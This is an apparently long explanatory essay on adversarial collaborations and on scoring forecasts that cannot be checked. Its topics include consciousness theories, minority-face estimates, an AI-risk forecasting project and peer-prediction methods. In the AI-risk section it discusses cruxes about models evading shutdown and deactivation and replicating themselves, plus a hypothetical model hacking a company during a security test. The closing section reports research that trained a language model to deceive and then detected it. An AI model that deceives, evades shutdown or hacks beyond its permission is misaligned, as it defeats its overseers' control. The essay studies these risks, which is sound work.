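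So the dispute is partly about what would count as evidence, which joint experiments are poorly suited to settle. Heterodox Academy's *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship* warns that the method is likely to work less well when the parties disagree about what valid evidence is. In *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, McQueen and Mueller (2026) offer a template for theoretical disputes that experiments can't readily resolve, which may suit the argument about IIT's core better.

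Later work from related projects has so far mostly prepared new tests rather than settled the old ones. In *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness*, Corcoran, Haun and colleagues (2025) brought together proponents of IIT and two rival theories to review together what each can predict and explain. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for testing IIT and GNWT in monkeys and mice. The plan includes thresholds for Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The animal work matters because IIT's proponents have said that denser recordings from early visual areas could show whether the synchrony was really absent. If those recordings don't find it either, too few electrodes can no longer be the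 explanation.

Cogitate also planned a second experiment, and the team has released its data for others to analyse. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* (2026) describes part of that release. The data release may be one of the project's more useful products, since researchers who trust neither camp can check the analyses themselves.

### Why people see too many minority faces

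The second dispute began with a much narrower question, about how people estimate the size of minorities. People tend to overestimate how common a rare thing is in a group they have just seen, whether it is blue marbles among red ones or Black faces among White ones. In 2022, Rasha Kardosh and colleagues reported that social knowledge makes this error larger. In one experiment, White American participants saw displays in which a quarter of the faces belonged to the smaller group. They overestimated that group more when it was Black than when it was White. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, attribute the error to salience, arguing that minorities attract attention and stick in memory, so people think they have seen more of them.

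Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, suspected a simpler explanation, that darker faces had stood out more because the background was white. They repeated the experiment with 199 people, using a white background in one version and a black one in the other, and the difference between Black and White minorities depended on which background people saw. They then tested 195 people with dark and light grey discs, which don't belong to any social group, and got the same pattern.

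The background had more than a tiny effect, accounting for about 9% of the otherwise unexplained variation with faces. With discs, it accounted for about 8% when people judged each display separately and 3% when they gave one estimate for the whole experiment. For a comparison like this, the share is F / (F + degrees of freedom), where F is the test statistic, so the figure for faces is 18.35 / (18.35 + 185).

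Gayet and colleagues had shown that brightness could produce the pattern. They concluded only that the original experiment didn't justify the social explanation. Social knowledge could still have contributed alongside brightness.

Mellers, Yuan and colleagues brought members of both camps together in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026). Barbara Mellers had arbitrated the dispute about Linda the bank teller 25 years earlier. This time, the researchers used large language models to extract the competing claims, organise them to find the central disagreements, and draft experiments to test them. The human collaborators then refined the drafts into two experiments and preregistered them.

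Both experiments varied which ethnic group was the minority in the display and which made up the participants' communities. An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose a quarter of the faces in each display belong to the smaller group, and people overestimate any such group by 6 percentage points. Suppose also that the background makes Black faces stand out, which adds 4 points. If social knowledge matters, people overestimate a group by another 3 points when it is also a minority where they live.

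| Minority in the display | Position in the participant's community | Estimate if only brightness matters | Estimate if social knowledge matters too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black faces | Minority | 35% | 38% |
| Black faces | Majority | 35% | 35% |
| White faces | Minority | 31% | 34% |
| White faces | Majority | 31% | 31% |

Brightness can make one display look different from another, but it can't explain why people from different communities give different estimates for the same display. The experiment therefore doesn't need to remove every visual difference between the faces, which would be difficult with photographs of real people.

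In the real data, people again overestimated the share of minority faces. They overestimated it more when the group was also a minority in their own community, as Kardosh's camp had expected. After both camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged.

That is a better outcome than most collaborations can report, but convergence can mean that one camp moved a long way or that both moved a little, and they can still disagree at the end. The mechanism is also open to argument. People who live among few members of a group have seen fewer such faces, so those faces might draw attention because they are unfamiliar, without any knowledge of who is a minority. The comparison between communities doesn't by itself separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of knowing who is a minority.

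Kardosh and Sklar are also in another dispute about the same error. Their opponents in that dispute think that people who are unsure of a number shift their answer towards what they expected, which inflates estimates of small groups in surveys. Kardosh and Sklar reply that when 45% of the faces in a display were Black, participants' average estimates were above 50%, and that expecting a minority to be below half couldn't raise an estimate above half. They accept that both processes probably contribute, so the joint study has settled one checkable part of a larger argument.

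### What the language models contributed

Mellers and colleagues say they did not compare their AI-assisted collaboration with an ordinary one or with any other way of resolving disputes. Nobody can tell from this study whether the models improved the experiments, saved time or affected the convergence. The same people might have reached the same design in a few long meetings without the models.

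The division of labour was sensible, though. If a model misstates a scientist's position, the scientist can correct it. If an experimental design is biased, the camp it disadvantages can reject it. Neither check requires anyone to know the answer to the main question, so this is a much safer job for an AI system than deciding who is right.

Mellers and colleagues also suggest that an AI tool can act as an impartial observer and strengthen perceptions of fairness. Perceived fairness may well help persuade hostile scientists to work together, but it is not evidence that the model is impartial. A summary could seem fair to everyone even if it left out a possibility that is awkward for both camps.

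*Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) goes further by introducing a system for deciding between theories of cognition even when the models and experiments have to be discovered along the way. Because people do less of the design, it matters more whether the theories' supporters can still object before the system produces a result.

### Why one dispute moved further

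Any explanation of the contrast is an inference from two cases, which differ in subject, scale and the use of AI. The outcomes also aren't quite comparable, because Mellers and colleagues tracked the camps' confidence, while the Cogitate paper contains each side's written interpretation. Dehaene or Tononi may have become somewhat less confident without saying so.

With that caveat, the most plausible reason is that the minority-face experiments tested the disputed claim directly. One camp said that social position affects estimates and the other doubted it, so the experiments varied social position and measured the estimates. Cogitate, by contrast, tested claims several steps removed from the theories. Proponents of IIT start with features of experience, such as its richness and unity, and ask what sort of physical network could produce them (The New York Times, 2025). To test IIT by looking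 for a fast rhythm in the visual cortex, one also has to assume that the network is at the back of the brain, that its connections show up as synchrony, that the synchrony has a particular frequency, and that a dozen electrodes can detect it.

Philosophers call these auxiliary assumptions. According to the Duhem-Quine thesis, a failed prediction alone never shows whether the theory or one of its auxiliaries is wrong. Suppose, for example, that a scientist gives a theory a 70% chance of being true and the auxiliary assumption, independently, a 60% chance. If both are true, the experiment produces the predicted result 90% of the time, and otherwise 30% of the time.

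The prediction fails. The chance of this was 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.34 if the theory is true, and 0.7 if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the theory drops from 70% to (0.7 × 0.34) / (0.7 × 0.34 + 0.3 × 0.7), or 53%. The probability of the auxiliary drops further, from 60% to 38%.

| Confidence in the auxiliary beforehand | Theory before | Theory after | Auxiliary after |
|---|---|---|---|
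| 60% | 70% | 53% | 38% |
| 95% | 70% | 30% | 88% |

If a registered prediction relied on a shaky auxiliary assumption, a scientist can therefore see it fail and still reasonably think the theory is more likely true than false. This means a refusal to concede isn't always proof of bias. But a scientist who decides only after the failure that the assumption was shaky can use the same reasoning to avoid conceding.

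The two disputes also differed in how much the researchers had to lose. Dehaene and Tononi were defending the theories they are known for. Gayet and colleagues had criticized the 2022 experiment's controls, and that criticism was fair whatever the new experiment found. Kardosh's camp had other evidence for salience, so it could have given up the social effect and kept the rest of its account. It is impossible to say how much this mattered, because the camps with less at stake also had the cleaner experiment.

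Future collaborators could at least separate reasonable caution from excuses. Before seeing any data, each side could write down how confident it is in the theory and in every auxiliary assumption, and how likely the predicted result would be if some of them were false. Anyone could then use the actual result to calculate how far that side's confidence should fall. If IIT's proponents had done this, readers would know whether they doubted the 12 electrodes before they saw the data.

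## An adversarial collaboration on the risk from AI

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried an adversarial collaboration on whether AI will wipe out humanity this century. The camps in the dispute about minority faces could run an experiment, but no experiment available now can answer this question, and waiting for the outcome is not a useful alternative. The participants instead looked for events in the next few years that ought to change their minds.

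In 2022, the institute had asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to the report on the 2023 project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues). *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but that neither side materially moved the other.

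### Eight weeks of argument

For the follow-up, the researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants, whom the researchers expected to put the risk above 10%, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, suggested some of the concerned participants and some of the background reading for the sceptics.

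The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a call with an opponent in which both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

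After eight weeks, the concerned group's median forecast had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's figure was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end.

The arguments achieved even less than this small movement suggests. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4. One sceptic doubled a forecast simply because most other participants had given higher ones. That is a good reason, since disagreement among able people is a sign that somebody has made a mistake, but hardly anyone else gave it.

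### What a crux is worth

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, which are checkable questions whose answers should change someone's mind about the main question. Nearly all were about events before the end of 2030. The researchers turned the best ideas into 33 questions that participants spent about ten minutes on and four that they spent about an hour on.

For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if it didn't, because a coherent overall forecast of catastrophe must equal the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

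One sceptic's forecast broke the same rule. On a call, the sceptic realised they had perhaps a 50% chance of changing it within seven years, almost certainly upwards. If so, the forecast was already too low, and the sceptic multiplied it by ten. The rule also limits how much a sceptic can expect to learn. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1%.

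Value of information measures how far a person expects the answer to a crux to move their forecast:

value of information = P(yes) × D(forecast if yes, forecast now) + P(no) × D(forecast if no, forecast now)

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities. It is zero when the two are equal, and it gives changes near 0% more weight than subtraction would. The most valuable possible crux would reveal whether the catastrophe happens, and Rosenberg and colleagues also express each crux's value as a share of the value of that crux.

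Suppose somebody now gives catastrophe a 20% chance and considers three invented cruxes.

| Crux | Chance of yes | Catastrophe if yes | Catastrophe if no | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models learn to evade shutdown | 25% | 50% | 10% | 17% |
| The economy grows quickly | 50% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| An AI system kills thousands | 1% | 80% | 19.4% | 1.7% |

With logarithms to base 10, the first crux is worth 0.25 × 0.097 + 0.75 × 0.016 = 0.036, and the maximum is 0.217. The crux about growth is worth nothing because this person would say 20% either way, even though its answer is as uncertain as it could be. The crux about deaths would change this person's mind the most, but it is worth little because the deaths will probably never happen.

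Value of discrimination applies the same idea to two people and measures how much their disagreement should shrink, on average, once they know the answer. The researchers estimate the chance of a yes by taking the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which is a compromise between their estimates. A negative value means that the two will probably disagree more once they know the answer.

The best crux by this measure was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". The report illustrates this crux with a typical pair, called Blake and Yael.

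| | Chance of yes | Catastrophe now | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The two sides' compromise on the chance of a yes is 22.2%. They now differ by 22.7 percentage points, and would differ by 30.3 after a yes and 19.2 after a no. On average they will differ by 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points, which is about 1 point, or roughly 5%, less than now. The researchers' logarithmic measure gives a reduction of 5.35%.

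The gap is expected to narrow because METR will probably not find these abilities, and Yael will then become a little less worried. If METR does find them, Yael will become more worried, Blake's view will barely change, and the gap will grow to about 30 points.

Almost all of the expected narrowing comes from the disagreement about how likely a yes is. Yael's two conditional forecasts average 22.9% when weighted by Yael's own 31.5% probability of a yes, but 21.9% when weighted by the compromise probability. If two people agree on a crux's probability, they can't expect its answer to shrink the gap between them. A search for cruxes should therefore start with short-term events that the two sides consider unequally likely.

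### Which events would change their minds

These are the median answers on six of the real cruxes. The starting forecasts were 25% for the concerned group and 0.10% for the sceptics.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: catastrophe if so | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: catastrophe if so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1.0% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
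| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% |

Growth and compulsory testing of AI systems before release were two of the six cruxes that had no value for the median person in either group, although people argue about both a lot.

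For each group, the most valuable crux for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would worry much less if alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, became less worried. The median sceptic's view wouldn't change, so this crux would probably widen the gap, by about 10% for the median pair. Participants presumably expected that whatever persuaded people whose reasoning they trust would persuade them too, not that they would copy their peers.

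These forecasts are fragile. One question was about two successive AI disasters, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. After ten minutes on it, the concerned participants gave a median forecast of 37% for catastrophe following such disasters. After an hour on practically the same question, their median was 17%, which made the disasters a mildly reassuring sign instead of an alarming one. With 11 people in each group, chance could also have changed most of the rankings.

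### Three explanations for the gap

Critics of the 2022 tournament, including the blogger Scott Alexander, suspected that participants hadn't engaged with the arguments for long enough. The follow-up gave them more time, moderators and sessions with outside experts. At the end, each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other did. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the critics' explanation in their summary and strong evidence in their conclusion. The weaker description seems right to me. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's case left out its first argument, that human survival requires many things to go right. The concerned participants also put in less than half as much time as the sceptics, and some people on both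 sides complained that the others had misunderstood them.

No single crux accounted for more than about 5 to 10% of the disagreement between the two groups' forecasts of catastrophe. If the groups disagreed mainly because they expected different things to happen by 2030, their forecasts should have come close together once they assumed the same near-term events. But the researchers didn't ask about combinations, and several alarming events together might move a sceptic much further than any one of them.

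People may also have imagined different events when they read the same question. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post argued that the METR crux could require work that would take a team of human engineers. A sceptic might picture a model that technically passes the test, while a concerned participant pictures one that governments can't turn off. Some of the apparent disagreement about the implications of a yes could then come from having different events in mind.

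Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the groups also have different general outlooks. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that everyone would die only if many things went wrong. The concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and thought that many things would have to go right for humans to survive.

Such starting points can greatly change the final estimate. If catastrophe requires five steps, a person who gives each step a 76% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, puts the risk of catastrophe at about 25%, while someone who gives each step a 25% chance puts it at about 0.1%. Neither needs to believe that any single step is nearly certain or nearly impossible.

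The outlook explanation fits what participants wrote, but the project didn't test it. A test would check whether the same people disagree in this way about subjects other than AI. In the 2022 tournament, experts thought extinction was more likely than superforecasters did for every cause, but the difference was much larger for AI. This suggests that general outlook explains part of the disagreement and views about AI explain the rest.

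### Closer over a thousand years

The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Both expected AI to outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought a long tail of important tasks would still need people, or that robots would lag behind.

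The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, and median human well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. The figures are medians, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%.

| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

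Over the whole period, the concerned group therefore gave a 40% chance of a bad outcome and the sceptics 30%. Those totals are close for groups that differed by a factor of 170 on the main question, but the two groups feared different outcomes. For the years before 2100, the sceptics worried almost entirely about outcomes that most people would survive, such as a surveillance state. The concerned group's medians for three kinds of extinction add up to 15.5%.

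### Is trusting a long argument a bias?

Rosenberg and colleagues observed that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about whether this is a fault. One thought it depended on whether the concerned participants reason this way about everything. If they do so only about AI, it may be special pleading for an idea they are attached to.

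Another reader proposed that the difference comes from the positions themselves. AI has never wiped out a species, so sceptics can appeal to precedent. Anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to explain why the future will be different, which will usually involve theory. On this account, the two groups might trade styles of argument if their conclusions were reversed.

A third reader accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. This reader also argued that the incentives are lopsided, since AI safety researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. The reader thought that an argument that fails to persuade intelligent people with good track records is probably not good enough.

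That last point has some force, but it assumes that the sceptics' forecasting records come from relevant questions. Most evidence about skilled forecasters comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, where precedent is a good guide. Relying on precedent could also be a bias if it leads people to underestimate a technology that keeps breaking trends. One could test which habit is worse by checking whether people who trust long arguments forecast more accurately than people who don't, but nobody in this debate had such data.

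### The forecasts that have come due

There is now some evidence on the sceptics' short-term accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

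| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results aren't independent, since language models improved faster than expected and this affected all four. Treated as a single surprise of average size, they favour the experts by about 3 to 1. If they were independent, they would favour the experts by 65 to 1, because the chance of all four together would be about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures and about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters'.

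Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. In 2024, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

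On one of the 2023 cruxes, a question about famous mathematical problems, the sceptics gave a striking advance in AI a higher chance than the other side did. The question covered the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved Millennium Prize problems and the remaining problems from David Hilbert's 1900 list.

If the answer is yes, the sceptics' median forecast of 20% earns a better Brier score (0.64) than the concerned group's 10% (0.81). But the groups' own answers imply that even a solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics should leave their disagreement about catastrophe roughly unchanged. Their median probabilities of catastrophe after a yes were 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics, the same as at the end of the project.

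An event could resolve only part of another crux, which was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power, for example by hacking autonomously. Suppose a model breaks into a real company's systems during a security test, and its developers stop the test. The break-in seems to count as autonomous hacking, but it's unclear from the question's wording whether stopping the test counts as trying to disable or destroy the system.

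### From a short-term record to a forecast for 2100

Forecasting AI benchmarks more accurately is evidence of a better understanding of how fast AI is progressing. It is weaker evidence of being right about the risk, because the sceptics already expected powerful AI this century. If a sceptic who put the risk at 0.12% went from 90% sure to certain that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, and changed nothing else, their forecast of the risk would rise to about 0.13%.

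A sceptic who was surprised by the speed should probably revise their forecast by more than that. Some sceptics said their forecasts would be quite different for later centuries, because dangerous AI would take a long time to develop and then to do its damage. If powerful AI arrives decades early, it has more time to do that damage before 2100. But how much this raises the risk depends on whether such systems would have goals that lead them to kill people, and a mathematics benchmark provides almost no evidence about that.

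The tournament's results don't help to choose between the groups' long-term forecasts. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on the various long-term risks. Accuracy may still matter, because the tournament was a poor test of who would foresee an unprecedented catastrophe. Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change.

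A single number also doesn't show how little anyone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance, not randomness, and that probability isn't always the best tool for describing it. If a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides you can't see, you could report that the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. Many participants in the 2023 project stressed how speculative their forecasts were, and a range of this kind would have shown whether a sceptic's 0.12% was a confident estimate or a guess.

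Nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 yet, though methods such as reciprocal scoring try to get around this. The institute can check the conditional forecasts sooner, by asking the same 22 people for new forecasts when most of the cruxes resolve in 2030 and seeing whether they moved as far as they said they would. In 2023, the concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but several of them then became less worried when governments started to pay attention, which already gives some reason to doubt such predictions.

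## Scoring forecasts that cannot be checked

Forecasting tournaments work partly because scores give people a reason to put in effort and show organisers whose judgment to trust. Forecasts for 2100, like those in the persuasion tournament, can't be scored soon enough for the scores to be useful. A forecast of how many lives a policy would save can never be scored if no government adopts the policy. Researchers have therefore tried to score forecasts by comparing them with other people's answers, or with the same forecaster's answers to related questions.

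### Predicting the other forecasters

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a fairly simple procedure:

1. Recruit forecasters with strong records on questions that did resolve.
2. Divide them into teams that can't communicate with each other, and let members of the same team share what they find.
3. Ask each forecaster to predict the median forecast of the other team.
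4. Pay forecasters more the closer they come, as measured by squared distance.

To predict the other team's judgment, a forecaster has to work out what careful people would conclude from the evidence. If the forecaster expects the team to aim for accuracy and has no reason to think it will err in a particular direction, the best prediction of the team's judgment is the forecaster's own best estimate of the truth.

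Whether forecasters do careful work under this method depends on what they expect of each other. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say 0 without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize if all three agree. If all three say 0, they win, and none of them can gain by doing the work alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and everyone expects careful modelling to lead to the same number, they have to do it too. This is why the method needs people who care about their reputations. The method then leads forecasters to the answer that careful people reach, which may still be wrong.

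Private information is harder to deal with. Suppose a published model predicts 100,000 deaths, a forecaster's own research suggests 200,000, and the two are equally reliable. The forecaster's best estimate of the truth is 150,000. But the other team has seen only the published figure and its own research, and the forecaster should expect that research to suggest 150,000 on average. If the other team also averages its two figures, it will predict about 125,000, so a forecast of 125,000 scores best. If the other team reasons in the same way, the best-scoring forecast moves even closer to 100,000, and everyone's research is wasted.

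Karger and colleagues avoid this in their mathematical model by assuming that forecasters begin with no shared information. In practice, they recommend large teams that pool what they know. If each person has a 10% chance of finding a given fact, a team of 50 would miss it 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰), compared with 28% for a team of 12.

### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

The first test used questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid-19 cases in New York, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned the participants to three groups. The first group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy. The second competed for the same prizes by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, who answered the same questions. In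 the third group, the winners were drawn at random.

The table gives the median error in each group, in standard deviations from the lottery group's average. Lower is better.

| Group | People | Error of the middle estimate | Error of the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored on real outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
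| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, reciprocal scoring did practically as well as scoring on real outcomes (p = 0.40). On the secondary measure, which also covered how high or low people thought the number might go, it did slightly worse (p = 0.03). The groups scored by these two methods both clearly beat the lottery group.

This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try. It is weaker evidence about unanswerable questions, because the superforecasters were competing for a prize based on the real outcomes. The reciprocal group was therefore predicting the forecasts of people who had a reason to be accurate. On an unanswerable question, nobody in either group would have an incentive tied to the real outcome.

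In the second test, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year, and how many fewer would die under each of 11 policies and two packages of policies. They had to assume that the government adopted each policy immediately. Without that instruction, a forecaster might predict more deaths with a mask mandate than without one, simply because governments impose mandates when many people are dying.

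The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. This agreement looks encouraging, as do some of the rankings. For instance, the forecasters expected little from banning gatherings of more than 50 people, which fits a later study of restrictions in Europe. But they ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders work. Karger and colleagues point out that the stay-at-home order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

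One of the forecasts did have an answer. The median forecast for American deaths in 2020 with no new policy was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. That fell between the forecasters' 75th and 95th percentiles, so the miss was not extreme. Still, if the other team's median was near the combined one, someone who correctly predicted 379,000 would have earned less than someone who said 280,000.

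In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Asking people to predict the consensus discourages dissent. Peer prediction, a wider family of methods, instead scores a report by how much it helps to predict other people's reports, and some versions can reward a minority. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The answer then earns an information score:

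information score = log(actual share / predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. For two numbers, this is the square root of their product, so predictions of 10% and 40% give a predicted share of 20%.

Suppose people in a survey say whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney and predict what share of respondents will say Canberra. Thirty percent say Canberra. Half of the respondents predicted 10% and the other half 40%, which gives a geometric mean of 20%. Everyone who said Canberra scores log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, using natural logarithms. The geometric mean of the predictions for Sydney is 73.5%, so everyone who said Sydney scores log(0.70/0.735) = −0.05. Canberra scores higher, although most people chose Sydney, because Canberra was more common than predicted. This can happen when those who know the right answer also know that many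 others get it wrong.

A second score rewards accurate predictions, so that people take predicting seriously. It is the sum, over the possible answers, of the actual share times log(predicted share / actual share). In this example, it is −0.02 for those who predicted 40% for Canberra and −0.15 for those who predicted 10%.

The case for honesty rests on the idea that a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. Suppose everyone believes at first that either 60% or 20% of people privately favour a policy, and that the two are equally likely. By Bayes' theorem, someone who favours it should now give the 60% figure a 75% chance, and predict that 50% of people favour the policy. Someone who opposes it should predict 33%. If everyone else answers honestly, these are the information scores a person can expect:

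| Private view | Says "favour" | Says "oppose" |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the policy | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Opposes the policy | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both do better by telling the truth. The organiser doesn't have to know what anyone believed beforehand, which makes the method much easier to use than earlier ones.

The proof assumes that people start with the same beliefs, update them by Bayes' theorem, try to maximise their expected score and expect the others to be honest. It also assumes there are enough people that one person's answer hardly changes the averages. Even then, honesty isn't the only stable arrangement, because a group that agreed to swap the words "favour" and "oppose" would score just as well.

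The assumption about starting beliefs is the difficult one for unsettled questions. Experts who disagree about the origin of Covid-19, for example, often started with quite different views about laboratories and animal markets. A method that gets people to say what they believe also can't establish whether the belief is true, so no scoring rule would have produced the right answer if nobody in the survey had heard of Canberra.

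### Peer prediction among language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to AI systems. Several models, called participants, answer a question. A separate and possibly much weaker model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read is scored by the change in the natural logarithm of that probability. If the estimate rises from 2% to 6%, the score is log 3, or about 1.10. If it falls from 2% to 1%, the score is about −0.69. The procedure repeats this for every pair of answers.

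An honest, informative answer should help the expert predict the other answers, and a misleading one should not. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is a stable strategy when all the models start with the same beliefs. When their starting beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately stable if the pool of participants and experts is large and varied enough.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. The questions had known answers, which they used only to check the results. In one experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model with 7 billion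 parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well.

Peer prediction could also tell honest participants from deceptive ones when they were more than a hundred times the expert's size. Models acting as ordinary judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models only 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert depends on what it reads, so a misleading answer does more damage to its predictions and lowers the participant's score more. A strong expert can work out most answers alone, so the participant's contribution hardly matters.

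These results are impressive, but they are mainly about lies, and the method was much less reliable at identifying correct answers. Average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the models' starting beliefs differ more outside the sciences. If so, the method is weakest on the questions that most resemble unsettled ones.

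The choice of expert also matters a lot. On individual answers, scores from an expert with half a billion parameters correlated with correctness at 0.19, while scores from one with 7 billion correlated at −0.16. The larger model did better as an ordinary judge, at 0.24. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying out experts on a few tasks with known answers, which is sensible but brings back the need for an answer key.

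Deceivers can also outnumber honest participants. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert model, deceivers scored higher than honest participants once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still scored higher when the group was evenly split, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

### Checking a model against itself

Consistency checks need only one forecaster. The tester asks a model related questions in separate conversations and checks whether the answers are coherent. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, and the probability that two events both happen should equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first.

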